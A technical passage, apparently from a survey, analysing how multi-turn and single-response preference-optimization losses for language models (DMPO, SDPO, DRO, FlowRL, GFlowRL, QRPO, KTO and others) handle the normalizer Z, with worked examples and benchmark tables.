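The formula for d* ignores that an agent must reach a state before it can act there. In the example where searches always work, searching and answering from memory both get zero reward at the first turn, so the formula leaves them equally frequent. It also makes the answers that follow a search four times as frequent as the searches, which is impossible under any policy. The paper acknowledges that its optimum may be unattainable and calls the loss a good approximation. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives the attainable optimum for a similar penalty, in a setting with long-run average rewards. There the exponent contains the advantage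 of an action instead of the raw reward, and the dependence on the state returns because the advantage includes changes in state values.

Normalizing by length also means assuming that judges compare average rewards per turn. With little discounting, a success after five turns then counts about twice as much as the same success after ten.

If the environment is deterministic, all trajectories have T turns, and judges compare total rewards, DMPO's minimizer maximizes reward minus a per-turn KL penalty with weight βφ(t, T). The values telescope as before, but the agent can move further from the reference policy at later turns. In the example with γ close to 1, the penalty at the second turn is half as strong, so the agent searches with probability 0.833 and answers thoroughly with probability 0.98, instead of 0.8 and 0.875. When lengths vary, φ at the second turn is 0.5 in a two-turn trajectory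 and 0.9 in a ten-turn one. The length isn't known in advance, so no fixed schedule of penalties matches the loss.

The paper tests DMPO on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (a text environment for school science experiments), and ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). The table shows average rewards when many losing trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words. "Unseen" tasks are of a different type from the training tasks.

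| Test set | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. With cleaner losing trajectories, Llama-2 scored 0.701 on WebShop when trained with DMPO and 0.698 with ETO, a method that applies DPO's loss to whole trajectories. The gap was wider on seen ScienceWorld tasks, where the scores were 0.724 and 0.685. These gains may not come from the normalizer. DMPO has an extra setting to tune, γ, and with noisy data a small γ worked best on WebShop. A small γ gives later turns almost no weight in the loss, so bad text in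 those turns does less harm.

A later comparison found no advantage for DMPO over ETO. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of scenarios called SOTOPIA-π and tested it on SOTOPIA, a separate benchmark of social conversations with goals such as negotiating. With the same training data, ETO averaged 5.45 and DMPO 5.43. Ma and colleagues also object that DMPO counts the discount twice and normalizes length without a rigorous proof. The objection about length is sound, but the one about the discount is doubtful, because γ cancels from the ratio of occupancy measures and its other use is only to describe how judges weight the turns.

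### Pairs that share a prefix

Developers can avoid the problem by comparing two actions after the same history. Both actions then share the normalizer Z(s), which cancels even if the environment is random, because Q already averages over the randomness that follows each action. But the log-odds of preferring a to a′ must equal Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), so judges must rate a step by how well the task would go if π* took over afterwards. In the example with unreliable searches, a judge who looked only at immediate rewards would be indifferent between searching and answering from memory, although the correct margin is ln 2.

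In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build such pairs for a 30-billion-parameter tool-using model. They restore the environment to a saved state, sample alternative actions and have the supervised model finish the task from each one, always choosing its most likely output. A program then checks the outcomes. If one action led to success and another to failure, the two form a pair, and DPO trains on that turn alone. After training on 1,150 pairs, the model's score on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, rose from 85.1 to 88.2.

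These labels measure how well the supervised model would continue, which can differ from Q under π*. In the example, if the reference policy continued, it would answer thoroughly only half the time, and searching would earn 0.486 on average. Labels based on that average would set the odds of searching at 1.6 to one instead of two to one. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) likewise applies standard DPO where a failed and a successful trajectory diverge, using only 161 pairs.

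SDPO, proposed by Ma and colleagues, compares segments that are between a single step and a whole trajectory in length. It finds a mistake in a conversation, samples five new continuations from just before it and keeps the best. It then compares a segment of that continuation with a segment of the original that has the same number of turns. Ma and colleagues argue that equal lengths remove the normalizer, but their argument relies on DMPO's occupancy formula, which would give the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1. Their loss weights the turns equally. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the value of the starting state already cancels because the two segments share a history, but making the segments equally long does not cancel the values of the states where they end.

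SDPO nevertheless had the highest average on SOTOPIA, 5.63. Ma and colleagues point out that a whole conversation may score higher because the other speaker behaved differently, and C measures this kind of luck. SDPO leaves fewer replies to chance by starting its continuations just before the mistake, although keeping the best of five favors lucky ones.

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, match similar states from a better and a worse trajectory and compare the actions taken in those states. Because the states differ, an offset V(s) − V(s′) remains, as it does between different prompts, and the loss drops it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead defines Q directly from preferences and improves the policy by solving a separate problem in each state, so it needs no trajectory loss.

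### Masking the environment's text

An agent's transcript includes text that the model did not write, such as tool results and retrieved passages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets out the usual rule for reinforcement learning, which is to mask this text by leaving its tokens out of the loss and to train on the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers. Masking is also correct for the log-ratios in DPO, because the environment gives a reply the same probability whichever policy is acting, so that probability cancels. But masking does not remove C, which comes from the values of the states that the replies lead to.

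The masked trajectory loss therefore still assumes that the history determines each reply. Xiong and colleagues state this assumption and argue that it holds for most code execution in mathematics. With their method, Gemma-1.1-it-7B rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K. They say the loss is biased when a person or another language model replies, and suggest estimating C with a learned value function. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also assumes deterministic transitions in its derivation for software repair. The assumption is reasonable for tests run in a sandbox, but less so for commands that depend on timing or a network.

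*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the masked loss to agents that query a financial data service. Historical prices fit the assumption, but a current quote can change between two runs. Compared with supervised training alone, DPO raised the final-answer quality of a 32-billion-parameter model from 1.93 to 2.71 on a five-point scale, but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.52 to 2.35. The larger model improved mainly because the share of its trajectories that left the task unfinished fell from 43.9% to 5.8%.

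The assumption is harder to defend in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In four of its ten groups of tasks, including customer service and twenty questions, another language model writes the replies. Even a fixed program's replies can be unpredictable to the agent. In the code-guessing game Mastermind, the secret code determines every reply, but the agent doesn't know the code, so a lucky guess changes V. The training still improved performance on new kinds of tasks, so the bias does not prevent useful learning.

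Truong and colleagues derive their trajectory loss from a closed form that includes the probabilities of the tools' replies in the policy. Maximizing over such a policy also makes good replies more likely, which no agent can do. In the example with unreliable searches, an agent following the formula searches with odds of 2.5 to one and finds a useful page 80% of the time. The error can be much larger when β is small. If β is 0.1 and answering from memory earns 1, the agent searches more than 99.9% of the time under the formula, but only 35% under π*.

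## Losses on single responses that estimate or fix the normalizer

Users often rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a program that tests code scores each attempt separately. With only one scored response per prompt, the loss can't cancel β log Z(x) by subtracting another response's reward, so it needs a value for this term. The harm from a wrong value depends mainly on where the training responses come from.

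### The squared loss

At π*, the reward minus the implicit reward equals β log Z(x) for every response. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* turns this into a loss by putting an adjustable function V(x) in place of the unknown term:

L(π, V) = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ].

The loss is zero only if every squared term is zero, which means that

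π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( ( r(x, y) − V(x) )/β ).

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 on the left and Z(x)·exp(−V(x)/β) on the right. So V(x) must equal β log Z(x), and π must equal π*. The argument requires data that include every response the reference policy can produce.

If V(x) stays at a wrong value, no policy reaches zero loss. The table shows which policy has the lowest loss in the three-response example, with β = 1 and responses drawn from the reference policy.

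| V | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.527 | 0.284 | 0.189 | 0.364 |
| 0 | 0.624 | 0.226 | 0.150 | 0.401 |
| 0.405 (log Z) | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.138 | 0.092 | 0.379 |

When V is too low, the target probabilities add up to more than one, and the policy that minimizes the loss lies closer to the policy that supplied the data. At V = −5, it nearly matches the reference policy. When V is too high, the minimizing policy exaggerates the advantage of A. Adding 5 to every reward does not change π*, but if V stays at zero, it has the same effect on the result as setting V to −5. This loss therefore depends on the absolute level of the rewards, unlike DPO.

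The same paper derives a formula for the compromise. Let μ be the policy that supplied the data, and let V^π(x) be the average under μ of the reward minus π's implicit reward, which is the best V for π. The minimizer for a fixed V is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp( [ r(x, y) − ( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) )·( V^π(x) − V(x) ) ] / β ),

where π is the minimizer itself. If V is too low, the extra term counts against responses that π produces more often than μ does. The paper also bounds the error in the log-probabilities. For V = 0 in the example, the bound is 0.19 and the largest actual error is 0.12.

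### Why a wrong V can drop out

For one sampled response, the gradient of the loss is

−β ( r − V − β log( π/π_ref ) ) ∇log π(y|x).

V contributes βV·∇log π(y|x) to the gradient. If the responses come from π itself, the average of ∇log π is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. V therefore has no effect on the expected gradient, which is −β times the gradient of J, but a poor choice of V makes individual steps noisier.

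With a fixed dataset, the average of ∇log π over the data is generally not zero. In the example at π* with V = 0, the bracket equals 0.405 for every response. If the responses come from π*, their effects cancel and the policy does not change. If they come from the reference policy, A makes up half of the data but two thirds of the policy's output. For a model with a separate score for each response, a gradient step then lowers A's score by 0.068 times the learning rate and raises B's and C's scores by 0.041 and 0.027 times that rate. Training moves the policy away from π* and ends at the policy in the table's second row.

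This invariance holds only if the gradient treats the sampled responses as fixed. Suppose a developer instead minimized the policy's average loss on its own samples, with a gradient that included how the policy changes which responses it samples. With V = 0, a policy that always answers A would have a loss of zero, because 0.693 − log 2 = 0 and the policy never produces B or C. The loss at π* is higher, although π* is the better policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) leaves the sampling out of the gradient because a policy could otherwise restrict itself to responses that are easy to fit.

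### Learning V from a fixed dataset

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) trains V together with the policy. Its main version, DRO-V, uses a second neural network for V. With unlimited responses to every prompt, the loss is minimized only when the policy is π* and V is β log Z.

With only one response per prompt, however, V could fit the data by itself, because setting V(x) to the observed reward and leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of zero. DRO-V can learn something useful from such data only because its value network has to generalize across prompts. In the experiments, some UltraFeedback prompts had several responses, which also limits this kind of fit.

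The researchers trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and had the language model PaLM 2 judge the answers. DRO-V beat the untrained model in 78.9% of comparisons at the smaller size and 81.5% at the larger. Against KTO, a method for good-or-bad ratings, it won 63.4% and 57.5%. When all prompts in a batch shared one value of V, the smaller model's win rate against the untrained model was 72.1%, compared with 76.6% when V could differ between prompts. This supports the theory, since a shared V is correct only if all the prompts have the same β log Z.

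A simpler version has no value network. Substituting the best V for each policy turns the loss at each prompt into half the variance of the reward minus the implicit reward. The variance is zero at π*, where this difference is the same for every response to a prompt. Estimating the variance takes at least two responses per prompt. With two, the loss becomes a squared error on reward differences, and the normalizer cancels. For single responses, the researchers took the variance across a batch of prompts, which again assumes that the normalizer is the same for every prompt. This version improved on the untrained model but did worse than DRO-V.

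### Learned normalizers in reinforcement learning

*FlowRL* also uses the squared loss with a learned normalizer, but it draws responses from a recent copy of the policy. The paper proves that the expected gradient is the gradient of a KL divergence between the policy and its target. By the argument above, this holds whatever the log Z network outputs, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

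Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced that network's output with random numbers (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1). The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.63 to 36.19. They conclude that the network contributes little. But for fresh samples, the theory predicts about the same result even if the network had learned log Z perfectly, so the test cannot show whether it had.

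A bad estimate of log Z can still make training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the gradient norm reached a million or more in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL removes the network that estimates log Z and instead averages r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the responses already sampled for each prompt. The expected value of this average is J(π)/β, which equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), so it underestimates log Z until the policy reaches π*. The error does little harm because the responses are sampled from nearly the current policy.

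GFlowRL averaged 40.92 on the same benchmarks, compared with 32.48 for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Most of GFlowRL's advantage over FlowRL seems to come from another change, a limit on extreme residuals, since it scored 37.02 without that limit. The change of estimator may matter more for larger models. FlowRL failed to converge on models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, while GFlowRL trained stably and scored 2.5 and 1.0 points above GRPO.

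Both methods also divide the log-ratio by the response's length, |y|, to stop long responses from dominating. Liu and colleagues show that the target policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y|·( r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) ) ),

where log Z now stands for whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. If all responses have L tokens, this is the same as dividing β by L. If lengths differ, the policy is no longer π* for any β, and a wrong log Z no longer drops out. An estimate that is too high by e adds e times the average of 1/|y| to the quantity that training minimizes, which favors longer responses. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion small because lengths vary only modestly among responses to one reasoning problem.

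### Sampling error in log Z

Averaging exp(r/β) over n responses from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z(x) whose logarithm is too low on average. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) derives this from Jensen's inequality and adds that the estimate of log Z is too high by more than b with probability at most e^(−b). No similar bound holds for underestimates.

To leading order, the average shortfall is

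Var( exp(r/β) ) / ( 2nZ² ).

*Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) proves this for any bounded positive quantity. In the three-response example, exp(r) is 2 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 and Z is 1.5. With n = 4, the shortfall is 0.014. If a developer used such estimates as V with data from the reference policy, the probability of A would fall only from 0.667 to 0.665.

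Now suppose that exp(r/β) is 20.1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 1. For n = 4, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.21, but the exact value is 0.33, because four samples are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The trained policy would then give the high-reward responses a total probability of 0.859 instead of 0.896. The 2026 paper also gives a correction, which estimates the formula's value from the same samples and adds it. Here it reduces the average shortfall to 0.15. It cannot remove the rest because 24% of the time none of the four samples has the high reward, so their variance is zero and the correction adds nothing.

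For some reward distributions, Z is impractical to estimate by sampling. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

### Normalizing over observed responses

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, compute the normalizer from the responses already in the dataset:

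Ẑ(x) = Σ_{y observed} π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The loss is the squared difference between log(π/π_ref) and r/β − log Ẑ, where Ẑ is a sum over the responses in the dataset. Ẑ is the right normalizer if the dataset contains every possible response. Otherwise it is too small, and the target probabilities of the observed responses add up to one, which leaves zero for the others. If the data contain only A and B, then Ẑ = 1.3 and the targets are 0.769 for A, 0.231 for B and 0 for C. A policy with these probabilities has J = 0.262, below the reference policy's 0.347.

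With a single response per prompt, the reward disappears from the loss because Ẑ has only one term. Then r/β − log Ẑ equals −log π_ref(y|x), and the target probability of the response is 1 whatever its reward. UltraFeedback has several responses per prompt, which avoids this extreme case, but they still have only a tiny share of the reference policy's probability. Training on the loss as written therefore at first makes both good and bad responses more probable, much as supervised training on all of them would.

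Faye and colleagues nevertheless report that the method outperformed supervised training, KTO and DRO on several models. Practical training stops far from the minimizer, so these results are little evidence of how well Ẑ estimates Z. If the responces come from the reference policy, the plain average of exp(r/β) would be a better estimate, because responses are already sampled in proportion to their probability under π_ref.

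### Rejected responses as samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from one good response per prompt, y₀, which they treat as a draw from π*. They add M responses from a proposal distribution μ and, with u for the implicit reward, minimize

−u(y₀) + log Σ_{i=0}^{M} exp( u(y_i) ).

The sum divided by M + 1 estimates the normalizer of a model proportional to μ(y|x)·exp(u(y)). Dividing by the constant M + 1 does not affect the gradient. With M = 1 the loss is exactly DPO's, so the rejected response in DPO acts as a one-sample estimate of a normalizer.

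This normalizer belongs to the model being trained and differs from Z(x). The loss fits that model to π*, so the loss's population minimizer is proportional to π_ref·(π*/μ)^(1/β). Pan and colleagues derived the same formula for chosen and rejected responses from separate sources. If μ is the reference policy, each response's reference probability is weighted by exp(r/β²) instead of exp(r/β). The two weights are equal at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 16 instead of 4.

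The main difficulty is that nobody can sample from π*, so in practice a preferred response is used instead. The proposed method, MC-PO, then picks the rejected response from several candidates with probability proportional to exp(u), which favors responses that the current model scores highly. Chen and colleagues report that MC-PO did better than existing methods on standard benchmarks and that an online version improved on it. They also prove that the estimated gradient of the log normalizer is unbiased if y₀ is drawn from the model being trained, because including y₀ in the sum compensates for the bias of the logarithm.

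### Rewards with a known normalizer

Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, so a developer who chooses that distribution can calculate it. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces the reward with its quantile R_q(x, y), the probability that a response from the reference policy has a reward no higher than that of y. If rewards are continuous, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every prompt, and

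Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

The loss is the squared loss with reward R_q and V = β log Z, which is about 0.77 at β = 0.1. At that β, training raises the probability of a response only if its reward is in the top 23% of rewards for responses from the reference policy.

The minimizer is π_ref·exp(R_q/β)/Z, where R_q is the quantile of a response's reward under the reference policy. It generally differs from π* for the original reward. No response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under π_ref (ten times at β = 0.1), however high its original reward. Matrenok and colleagues compare this target to sampling 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best. The target also resembles IPO's, since the quantile is a win rate against the reference policy.

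QRPO still has to estimate R_q by counting how many of a few reference responses score no higher than y. But this estimate is correct on average and enters the loss without a logarithm, so its noise averages out over many prompts. One reference response per prompt was enough for the best models on the Magpie-Air dataset, and three were enough on UltraFeedback.

The formula for Z fails when many responses share the same reward, as they do when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. In the three-response example, the quantiles are 1 for A and 0.5 for B and C. At β = 1, the true normalizer for these quantiles is 2.18, but the formula gives 1.72. The paper provides a separate calculation for tied rewards.

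The researchers trained 225 models with each method, all using the same reward model. The table shows the best models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. REBEL fits differences in implicit reward to differences in reward, so the normalizer cancels.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
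| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and about level with the best alternative on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. REBEL is the closest comparison because it also uses a squared loss on numerical rewards, but QRPO differs from it in the reward as well as in how it handles the normalizer. QRPO's best chat results came at β = 0.0003. At that setting, only responses better than 99.8% of the reference policy's should become more likely, so the drop in likelihood of most training responses is part of the target.

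### Good and bad labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses labels that mark a single response as good or bad. Its loss compares the implicit reward u with a reference point βz, where z is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. When both labels have equal weight, the loss is 1 − σ(u − βz) for a good response and 1 − σ(βz − u) for a bad one.

In principle, this reference point cancels the normalizer. βz is the policy's average implicit reward at the prompt. At π*, both u and βz contain the term −β log Z, so u − βz equals the reward minus the average reward under π*. For A in the example, u − βz is 0.288 − 0.057 = 0.231, and the reward minus the average reward is 0.693 − 0.462 = 0.231. KTO therefore compares a response's reward with the average reward, while DPO compares it with the reward of one other response.

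The estimate KTO uses in practice loses this cancellation. To avoid sampling from the policy, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averages the log-ratios, sets the average to zero if it is negative, and uses the result for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, and a single number also cannot cancel normalizers that differ between prompts.

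Even with an exact reference point, π* would not minimize KTO's loss. If users call a response good with probability p, its expected loss is p + (1 − 2p)·σ(u − βz). With z held fixed, as it is in KTO's gradient, this falls as u rises if p is above 1/2 and rises if p is below 1/2, so the loss has no finite target for u that reflects p. Suppose users call A good two times in three, and B and C half the time. The loss is then lowest for a policy that always answers A, for which J is zero. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) claims that KTO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, but its argument relies on a log-odds transformation that is not in KTO's loss.

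KTO still works well in practice. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO, compared with 40.0% with DPO. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score to 49.5%. The loss flattens for extreme values of u, so training slows before it reaches the extreme policy, and examples that strongly contradict the model, some of them mislabeled, have little influence.

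A logistic loss on the same labels has a finite target. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses −log σ(u − δ) for good responses and −log σ(δ − u) for bad ones, with a single shift δ for all prompts. For a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is an upper bound on the DPO loss for any δ. The target for u is δ plus the log-odds of a good label. In the example, if those log-odds equal the reward, the loss recovers π* only when δ = −log Z = −0.405, so −δ has the role of V. The paper sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses. With data from the reference policy, that midpoint would be about −0.07 at π*.

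A finite target did not help in the KTO paper's experiments. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's loss with the logistic loss but kept KTO's reference point, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.
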